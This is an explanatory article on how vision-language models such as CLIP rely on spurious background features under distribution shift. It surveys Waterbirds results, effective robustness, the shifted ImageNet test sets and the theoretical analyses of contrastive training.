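# Spurious correlations and distribution shift in vision-language models: why over-represented features overshadow core features

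## Core features, spurious features and zero-shot classification

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that learns from images and text together, usually from hundreds of millions of web pictures and their captions. People use these models to sort photographs, search image collections and answer questions about pictures. The models often recognise an object partly by its usual surroundings, so they make more mistakes when those surroundings change. These mistakes come from spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in most of the training data but have nothing to do with what defines the object.

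The usual example is a cow on grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that a commercial tagging service gave to three photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of cows by the sea, it gave "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal, and for the other, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal". Three pictures are weak evidence, but the main experiment used many images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. A classifier got 19.1% of the animal images wrong at locations it had trained on and 41.0% wrong at nine new locations. The region and species were the same and the mix of classes was similar, so the setting is the likely cause of the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the errors to 8.1% and 19.6%, so the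 error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations with most of the scene removed. Some of the remaining gap may come from lighting and camera type, which also differ between locations.

In a photo of a cow on grass, the cow's shape is a core feature, a property that defines the class and still identifies it when the setting changes. The grass is a spurious feature because it is correlated with the class in the training data but does not define it. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

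Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, express the cow problem as a small probability model. The background agrees with the class more than half the time in the training data, but the two are independent in the real world. The shift removes the link between cows and grass without changing the cows themselves. If background and class agreed 95% of the time in training, a classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on similar data and 50%, the same as chance, after the shift.

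### How a CLIP-type model learns and classifies

The main model family in this subject began with CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained both from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web.

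Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768 in the original. For every image and every caption in the batch the program computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Of the $N^2$ combinations, $N$ are true pairs. Contrastive training adjusts the encoders so that the true pairs become more similar and the mismatched pairs less so. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss that training minimises is

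$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. SigLIP, a later family of models from Google, scores each pair separately instead of comparing it with the others in the batch, but it also has an image encoder and a text encoder and classifies in the same way.

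The loss has no term for objects or backgrounds. Any property of an image that helps match it with its caption lowers the loss. Grass helps distinguish a photograph of a cow from one of a kitchen, but it doesn't help distinguish two cows on two pastures if their captions describe the animals. Caption richness therefore affects what the encoders learn, where richness means how much of an image's content the caption states and in how much detail. Xue and colleagues based two theorems on this effect.

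After training, the same two encoders can classify images with no labelled examples of the task, which is what "zero-shot" means here. The user writes a text prompt $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "A photo of a cow." The model then assigns image $x$ to the class whose prompt is most similar to it:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(f(x),\,g(t_c)\big)$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder. The wording of the prompt affects the result. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points by replacing bare class names with the sentence template, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 templates.

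An ordinary classifier is finally trained on labelled examples of its task. This stage can teach new spurious features, but it also lets developers correct old ones, for instance by adding pictures of cows on beaches. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) point out in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* that zero-shot use has no such stage, so any biases that pretraining left in the embeddings reach users directly. If most web pictures with "cow" in the caption also show grass, the embedding of a "cow" prompt may end up close to those of grass images, and the rule above uses that similarity without correcting it.

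A zero-shot model, however, should not be able to exploit patterns peculiar to a benchmark's training set, because it has not trained on that set. This argument explains much of the early optimism about CLIP. Radford and colleagues made it, but added in a footnote that a model can still exploit spurious correlations that its pretraining data and the test data share. The correlation between cows and grass is probably one of these, since cows stand in fields no matter who photographs them.

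### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Testing whether a model relies on the background requires images in which the background doesn't match the class. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made such images by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Their Waterbirds dataset labels seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

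Two classes and two backgrounds give four groups, a group being the test images that share one class and one value of the spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. A second spurious feature with two values would make eight. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\ \text{accuracy on group } g$$

In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on their usual background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each class is split evenly between water and land. After standard training on this data, a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group.

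With zero-shot CLIP the test measures something else. CLIP never trains on Waterbirds, so the 95% correlation in the training set cannot affect it, and any dependence on the background has to come from what it learned on the web. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, obtained these accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP:

| | On water | On land |
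|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Accuracy on waterbirds falls by 18.2 points when the background changes from water to land, and accuracy on landbirds falls by 8.6 points when it changes from land to water. Poor visibility in forest scenes cannot alone explain this pattern, because landbirds are classified more accurately there. Nor can the word "water" in the class name, because the prompts named species, such as the Laysan albatross.

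CLIP's worst-group accuracy is 70.1%, but an average can largely hide this. The plain mean of the four figures is 87.0%. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group by its share of the skewed training set. CLIP's weighted average is about 96%, because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the total. If CLIP got every one of them wrong, that average would fall by less than one point. The weighted average is a fair estimate of accuracy on images with the same group proportions as the training set, but a poor one where waterbirds often appear on land.

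The exact figures deserve some caution because Ranasinghe and colleagues did not use the ordinary zero-shot rule. They classified each image location by location, leaving out the locations that best matched the prompt "background", and they warn that results vary substantially with the choice of prompts. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. A CLIP model that they trained on only 12 million pairs did much worse, with accuracy on waterbirds falling from 80.2% on water to 48.1% on land.

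The scores for OpenAI's CLIP date from 2021, but *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) still describes the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2 as vulnerable to correlations between objects and backgrounds. Images of birds pasted onto backgrounds are also an artificial test. CounterAnimal, a later benchmark, uses real photographs instead.

### Effective robustness

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing the spurious feature in advance and labelling it. Often nobody has done this, so researchers instead compare a model's accuracy on a standard test set with its accuracy on a second set collected differently. Better models tend to do better on both sets, which complicates the comparison.

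Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate it with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set. The other scores 90% and 76%. The second model wins on the shifted set, yet it lost 14 points to the shift where the first lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore ask how far a model exceeds what its standard accuracy would predict, and call the excess effective robustness:

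$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

The baseline function $\beta$ is fitted to 78 ImageNet models without special robustness training, whose accuracies on the two sets fall close to a straight line after a logit transformation. Suppose $\beta$ predicts 68% accuracy on the shifted set for a model with 80% standard accuracy, and 79% for a model with 90%. The first imaginary model then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second has −3 points.

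A model with positive effective robustness can still perform poorly. On one test built from video frames, models trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points for the ResNet-50 models among them. Effective robustness also does not identify which feature caused a loss of accuracy. A model may score well above the baseline on a broad collection of photographs and still fail on waterbirds in a forest.

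### Three meanings of "over-represented"

Xue and colleagues describe spurious features that are over-represented in the training data and overshadow the core features. In the wider literature, "over-represented" can refer to frequency, co-occurrence or size in the image, and the evidence for each is separate.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in large pretraining datasets. Its main measure included only examples where both the image and its caption contain the concept. The zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points. The trend held in a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets. Most concepts are rare on the web, and models recognise them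 poorly. But frequency concerns a single concept, which can be frequent without being spurious, and adding more images of cows on grass would not help a model separate the cow from the grass.

Co-occurrence concerns a pair. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, separated it from frequency with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

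$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose "cow" appears in 1% of captions and "grass" in 2%. If the two words were independent, they would appear together in 0.02% of captions. If they actually appear together in 0.2%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is $\log 10$. Any pair of words with that ratio has the same PMI, however common or rare each word is.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images that each paired an ImageNet object with an accessory. A CLIP model was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The image generator might have drawn unusual pairs badly, so their second experiment, which used real photographs, is stronger evidence. They pasted a picture of another object, at most a tenth of the image's size, onto ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points, though the correlation between PMI and accuracy dropped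 from 0.97 to 0.75. On the generated images, the gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points in the smallest model to 13.4 in the largest.

This meaning is the closest to the cow-on-grass example, and it is the one in Xue and colleagues' probability model. Word counts measure it imperfectly because people who caption a photograph of a cow often leave out the grass. Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts often appear in the picture or in the caption but not in both. The PMI of "cow" and "grass" may therefore understate how often the two appear together in pictures.

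An object's size within an image can affect how strongly the image's embedding reflects it. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) rendered scenes with one large object and three small ones, then compared each scene's embedding with those of single-object pictures. With OpenAI's CLIP, the most similar picture showed the large object 65.2% of the time, and no small object exceeded 17.4%. With SigLIP, the large object's share was 77.7%. Abbasi and colleagues trace the effect to the encoders' vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into square patches. A larger object covers more patches, and they found that it also receives more of the attention from which the encoder forms its embedding. Position may also matter. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) examines a bias towards the centre of the image, using synthetic grids to isolate the effect of an object's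 position.

The rendered scenes pair objects with other objects, so applying the result to a cow surrounded by grass is an inference, though a natural one. If it holds, adding training photographs of cows on beaches would address only part of the problem. The photographs would weaken the co-occurrence of cow and grass, but a small cow would still cover few patches on any background.

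## CLIP on the shifted versions of ImageNet

The belief that training on images and text solves the problem dates from CLIP's first results. By 2015 researchers had announced an image classifier that beat human accuracy on ImageNet, but such classifiers did much worse on new pictures of the same objects. On the web page announcing CLIP, OpenAI suggested that these classifiers "cheat", as a student might pass an exam by practising only on past papers. Zero-shot CLIP could not do this because it was tested on ImageNet without being trained on the benchmark's data. OpenAI reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy under distribution shift.

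Radford and colleagues measured that gap on seven test sets. Two consist of video frames, and the other five of still images:

- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs in all 1,000 classes. Its makers repeated ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could, so the shift is mild.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes, such as paintings and cartoons.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
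- ObjectNet has photographs of real objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Many show an object in an unusual setting or from an unusual angle.

*MINT* (2025) and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), two recent papers on adapting CLIP, still test robustness on four of these datasets. Both leave out ObjectNet, the only one whose creators deliberately varied the background.

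Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. The two had the same accuracy on ImageNet itself:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
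| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

CLIP's lead over the ResNet-101 is largest on ImageNet-A, but this is the least informative comparison. ImageNet-A was filtered to keep only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, but it was not filtered against CLIP. A ResNet-101 is a deeper network of the same design as a ResNet-50, so it was almost certain to score near zero. CLIP's lead on ObjectNet is more impressive because ObjectNet's pictures were not selected by a model's mistakes. On ImageNet-V2, where the pictures are most like ImageNet's own, CLIP's lead is small.

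### Training a classifier on ImageNet labels

Radford and colleagues also kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its embeddings of ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, to 85.4%, and by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2. It fell on the other sets of still images, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on the renditions. It barely changed on the video frames. They estimated that the 9.2-point gain equalled about three years of progress on ImageNet, yet average accuracy under shift fell slightly.

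The encoder had not changed, so the losses must have come from how the probe weighted the information in the embeddings. The probe may have relied on features that predict the class only in ImageNet's photographs. Radford and colleagues asked whether the gain came from exploiting spurious correlations and wrote that they could not answer confidently.

The CLIP paper describes the model's advantage in effective robustness as almost entirely gone after this training, but the probe still scored about 84% on ImageNet-R, against 37.7% for the ResNet-101. Its effective robustness fell mainly because its 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet greatly raised the predicted score it is compared with. The advantage faded gradually as the number of labelled examples grew. With 16 per class, a probe matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), other CLIP models kept more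 of the advantage, retaining a significant part of their robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

These results did not show what made CLIP more robust. Radford and colleagues named its large and varied training data and its use of language as possible causes. Before CLIP, Taori and colleagues had found limited evidence that the data mattered. Among the more accurate models they tested, those with clearly positive effective robustness had mostly trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, although some models with extra data showed no benefit.

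### Captions, loss or data

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the use of language during training, the prompts at test time and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the number of images because earlier evidence showed that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

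To test the effect of language supervision, Fang and colleagues needed the same images with both captions and class labels. They built ImageNet-Captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. About 94% of these texts contain the name of the class. They trained CLIP models on the captions, and ordinary classifiers with the same image encoder on the labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Training the CLIP models from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

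These models were weak, and the best set of captions gave only 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet. A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took an encoder trained on the pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier had no text encoder, and the captions only supplied its labels, through a word search. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, while a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under shift.

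The prompts made little difference to robustness. In more than a hundred trials, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Replacing some of a model's predictions with random guesses has the same effect, because the accuracy of random guessing doesn't fall under shift. Several image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet also showed little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness was the kinds of images in its training data. If so, language helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied web pictures without paying people to label them.

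The argument works by elimination, so it does not identify which property of the images matters. It also compares captions with labels rather than poor captions with full ones. Flickr text is an odd kind of description. For example, one photograph of a duck has the title "Reflected Duck" and tags that include "lake" and "water". Fuller captions could still help, as Xue and colleagues' theory of caption richness predicts.

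In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) questioned Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the loss function matters little. Like Fang and colleagues, they trained ordinary classifiers on labels found by searching captions for class names, and compared them with CLIP-type models trained on the same source. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP-type models on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, but always less robust on YFCC. The choice of loss should not have mattered on either dataset if the images alone determined robustness.

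Both groups had worked with models of low accuracy, so Feuer and colleagues built a set of 100-class training collections on which classifiers and CLIP-type models could be more accurate. A classifier trained on one combination of 713,000 images, most of them from LAION, got 83.3% on the standard test and an average of 54.6% on four shifted sets, while a CLIP-type model got 53.0% and 29.6%. Another combination added about four million loosely labelled Flickr pictures, mostly of classes outside the test. The CLIP-type model trained on it was more accurate than the classifier, with 69.8% against 55.3% on the standard test and 32.7% against 17.9% on the shifted sets.

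Much of this reflects how well each method learned the basic task, so the difference in robustness is hard to isolate. Both models kept 54% of their standard accuracy under shift on a third combination, ImageNet with LAION pictures. The experiments show that loss function and data interact, and that how developers select the data matters. With the same loss and about the same number of YFCC pictures, choosing pictures whose captions named a class raised a CLIP-type model's average accuracy under shift from 5.4% to as much as 10.8%. The experiments' four shifted sets did not include ObjectNet, so the dispute has little direct bearing on backgrounds.

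*CLIMP* (2026) replaces the image encoder's usual vision transformer with Mamba, a network design that processes an image as a sequence. Trained on 12 million image-text pairs, the best version averaged 35.2% on five ImageNet variants, 2.0 points above the best transformer, though the transformer remained slightly better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A, the best version also beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data. This is evidence that architecture can matter more than the amount of data, but Fang and colleagues' conclusion was about the kind of data.

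### Effective robustness with two standard test sets

All these comparisons used ImageNet as the standard test set, which favours models trained on other data. A CLIP model trained on Flickr pictures scores lower on ImageNet than a model of similar quality trained on ImageNet. The baseline therefore predicts a low score for the CLIP model under shift, and the model scores higher than predicted.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the standard test set can reverse which models look more robust. Models trained on YFCC looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet when ImageNet was the standard test set and ImageNet-V2 was the shifted one, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard test set was drawn from YFCC.

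Their remedy was to predict accuracy under shift from both standard tests at once. With $x$ and $y$ for a model's accuracy on the two, the baseline becomes

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and expit is its inverse. Linear regression on many models gives the weights $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$.

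When ImageNet was the only standard, average effective robustness over four shifted sets was 5.96 points for models trained on LAION and 2.59 for those trained on YFCC. With two standards, these figures dropped to 0.00 and 0.77. Using two standards also gave far better predictions of accuracy on the shifted sets. In the comparison of ImageNet and LAION models, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, while the two standards together explained 98%. Shi and colleagues then checked larger LAION models that they had left out of the fit. The average effective robustness of these models fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

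One study concluded that zero-shot CLIP models are generally no more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison accounts for training data. A CLIP model might recognise 60% of sketches, but that score is about what one would expect from a model that does well on web pictures. The method needs a test set from each model's training data, and OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so the method cannot establish whether the conclusion holds for the original model.

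Another problem with the LAION figures is that a test set taken from LAION probably contains drawings, since LAION has many of them. Accuracy on that set would then partly measure skill with drawings, which would help explain why the second standard improved the predictions so much on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On ObjectNet the improvement was modest, with the share of variation explained rising from 85% to 91%.

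### Sketches and paintings in the training data

Sketches are a distribution shift for a model trained almost entirely on photographs, but they are common in the web data used to train CLIP. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near duplicates in LAION, but only 35% of those least similar to anything in it.

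To find out how much of CLIP's performance depended on training images that closely resembled the test images, the researchers retrained it without them. They started with about 200 million LAION pairs and added the ImageNet training images. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the test image than that one. The reduced dataset was therefore no more similar to the test set than ImageNet's training set was, as measured by CLIP embeddings.

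Removing close matches to the ImageNet-Sketch test images took out 8.3 million pictures and lowered CLIP's accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, 5.7 million pictures were removed, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test would have scored about 14% on the sketches, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out a gap in the procedure, which removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog but left sketches of other animals.

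Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, closed the gap by removing the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions. So were at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier study's removals. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on three datasets of 57 million pairs each and averaged their accuracy over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions:

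| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by almost half but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. After the researchers removed stray photographs from the rendition tests and stray renditions from the photograph tests, the drop on renditions was larger, from 39.6% to 17.8%. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 to 57 million image-text pairs. The researchers expect it to hold for larger sets, though the largest CLIP-type models train on billions of pairs.

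The two studies are more compatible than the second one's criticism of the first suggests. CLIP needs drawings in its training data to recognise a test sketch, but it does not need a near copy of that sketch. It can probably combine drawings of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a drawn dog. It does poorly at recognising drawn objects after training only on photographs, which is what ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test in ImageNet models. The shift on these two test sets was therefore different for CLIP and the ResNet-101.

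ImageNet-R has become much less useful for comparing models. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), four CLIP-type models with the same architecture but different training data failed on only 6.3% to 9.5% of its images. The paper attributes this narrow range to skills largely independent of the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiment suggests the simpler explanation that all four training sets contained many renditions.

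### What the test sets can show about backgrounds

Results on sketches and renditions are only indirect evidence of whether a model relies on spurious features. They test whether a model can recognise objects without the colours and textures of a photograph. A sketch of a cow may leave out the grass, but it seldom replaces it with a misleading background such as a beach. A model could do well on both test sets and still misclassify a photograph of a cow on a beach.

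Web data may not protect against unusual backgrounds, even though it protects against unusual styles. Renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION and cover many kinds of object. A particular pairing, such as a cow on a beach, is probably much rarer, and Qu and Xie found that CLIP is less accurate on pairs that seldom appear together in captions.

ObjectNet is the most relevant of the five, and CLIP's result there has held up fairly well. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed LAION pictures resembling those in any of their six test sets, accuracy on ObjectNet went from 44.0% to 44.4%. CLIP models trained only on photographs also kept their effective robustness, measured against ImageNet, on a combination of ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. Training on drawings therefore cannot explain the advantage. It might come from training on photographs of objects in many different rooms and positions,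 which neither experiment removed.

Even so, a score on ObjectNet does not isolate the effect of the background. The same picture may show an object in an odd place, upside down and from above, and the published averages do not separate these causes. A model that ignored backgrounds but handled rotation badly could get the same score as one with the opposite weakness. ObjectNet also has no equivalent of worst-group accuracy, because its images are not sorted by whether the setting suggests a wrong class.

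ImageNet-A also includes unusual backgrounds, but its makers chose images that one ImageNet model, a ResNet-50, misclassified. The spurious features that model relied on should therefore not help with these images. CLIP may rely on other spurious features, learned from web data, that this selection did not rule out. Scores on ImageNet-A also vary greatly among CLIP models. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' 2023 comparison, two small CLIP models of the same design had almost equal ImageNet accuracy, but the one trained on OpenAI's data scored 31.4% on ImageNet-A and the one trained on LAION scored 21.6%. On ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION model did better, scoring 49.4% to the other's 42.3%, so neither dataset made CLIP more robust in general.

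A fairer test would include photographs chosen to expose CLIP's own weaknesses. CounterAnimal does this, and ImageNet models are more robust on it than CLIP models. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP models beat standard ImageNet models on the natural shifts but generally showed no gain in robustness on the benchmark's other kinds of test.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) measures reliance on the background separately from accuracy in CLIP and SigLIP models, under changes such as rotation and scale. Larger models were consistently more accurate. Under rotation, one of the largest scored 57.4% and a small one 30.1%. But size alone did not guarantee robustness. Models trained on web data that developers had filtered or rebalanced relied less on the background.

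## When the background outweighs the object: two theorems on one model

A benchmark such as ObjectNet changes other image properties along with the background, and two trained models usually differ in both data and loss. A mathematical model avoids both problems because researchers can choose what the images contain and train every method on the same ones. Xue and colleagues built such a model to challenge Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images. They proved that contrastive training with rich captions relies less on a spurious feature than supervised training on class labels does. The following year, *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) made the spurious feature stronger in the same model and proved that contrastive training can still fail.

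### The two-feature model

Take two classes, cows ($y=+1$) and camels ($y=-1$), and two backgrounds, grass ($a=+1$) and sand ($a=-1$). Xue and colleagues describe each picture by two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature:

$$z_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad z_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2),\qquad \Pr(a=y)=p$$

The core feature is a number centred on the label, and the spurious feature is a number centred on the background. In training $p$ is close to 1, so nearly every cow stands on grass. After the shift $p$ is one half, so half the pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. An image and its caption are each represented by a long vector that contains both numbers plus random noise. In the basic version the caption's two numbers match the image's exactly, as if the caption described this particular cow and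 this particular patch of grass.

Xue and colleagues assume that the core feature varies a lot ($\sigma_{\text{core}}\geq 1$) and the spurious feature hardly at all. For example, cows differ in shape and colour, while grass is often plain green. With $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, the core feature has the wrong sign in 16% of pictures, which are in effect cows that look more like camels. A classifier that used only the core feature would therefore be right 84% of the time. No classifier can do better after the shift, because the background then carries no information about the class. Xue and colleagues round this limit up to 85%.

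### Why supervised training prefers the background

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, had already proved the supervised half of the comparison. Their theorem covers a linear classifier with far more parameters than training images. It requires that at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training images are matched and that at least 100 are mismatched, which implies a training set of more than 200,000. Under these conditions, and with an almost noiseless spurious feature, the classifier gets at least two thirds of mismatched test images wrong. Half the images are mismatched after the shift, so overall accuracy is at most

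$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac23$$

The proof compares two ways of fitting the training set perfectly. Suppose the set has 200,100 images, 100 of them mismatched. A classifier that uses the background has to memorise only the 100 mismatched images, while one that uses the animal's shape gets the wrong sign on about 32,000 images and has to memorise at least those. Either classifier can memorise an image by putting weight on that image's random noise, but this makes its weights larger. Gradient descent on this problem converges, up to scale, to the smallest weights that separate the classes, so the classifier ends up relying mainly on the background.

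The number of parameters matters here. Without any noise to memorise, a classifier trained with extra weight on the rare groups has a worst-group error below one quarter, even when 2,000 of every 2,001 images are matched. The extra weight doesn't help the large classifier, which converges to the same solution with or without it.

The theorem's conditions are extreme, but the pattern also appeared in simulations with milder ones. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them matched, worst-group error levelled off at about 55% for very large models, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the groups were the same size, the large models did better than all the small ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues also found that large models did worse only when the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature.

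### How contrastive training weights the two features

For the contrastive half, Xue and colleagues used a simplified version of CLIP's loss from Nakada and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*. Each encoder is a single matrix, $W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for text, and $s_{ij}$ is the inner product of the embeddings of image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss replaces CLIP's logarithms and exponentials with plain differences:

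$$L=\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\big[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert W_I^\top W_T\rVert_F^2$$

The sum falls when true pairs become more similar than mismatched ones, and the last term stops the weights from growing without limit. Training affects similarity only through the product $M=W_I^\top W_T$. In terms of $M$, the loss is

$$L=-\langle M,S\rangle+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert M\rVert_F^2$$

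where $S$ is the covariance between images and captions in the training set. The minimum is at $M=S/\rho$, provided the embeddings have enough dimensions. The trained encoders therefore reproduce the covariance of their training data. Xue and colleagues' key lemma follows. If $z$ holds the features of an image and $z'$ those of a caption, the trained encoders give the pair a similarity of about, up to a constant factor,

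$$\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,z_i\,z'_j$$

Here $C_{ij}$ measures how strongly feature $i$ in images varies together with feature $j$ in captions. If grass in images often accompanies "cow" in captions, grass in a new image raises that image's similarity to any text about cows.

In the two-feature model the covariances are

$$C_{\text{core,core}}=\sigma_{\text{core}}^2+1,\qquad C_{\text{spu,spu}}=\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2+1,\qquad C_{\text{core,spu}}=C_{\text{spu,core}}=2p-1$$

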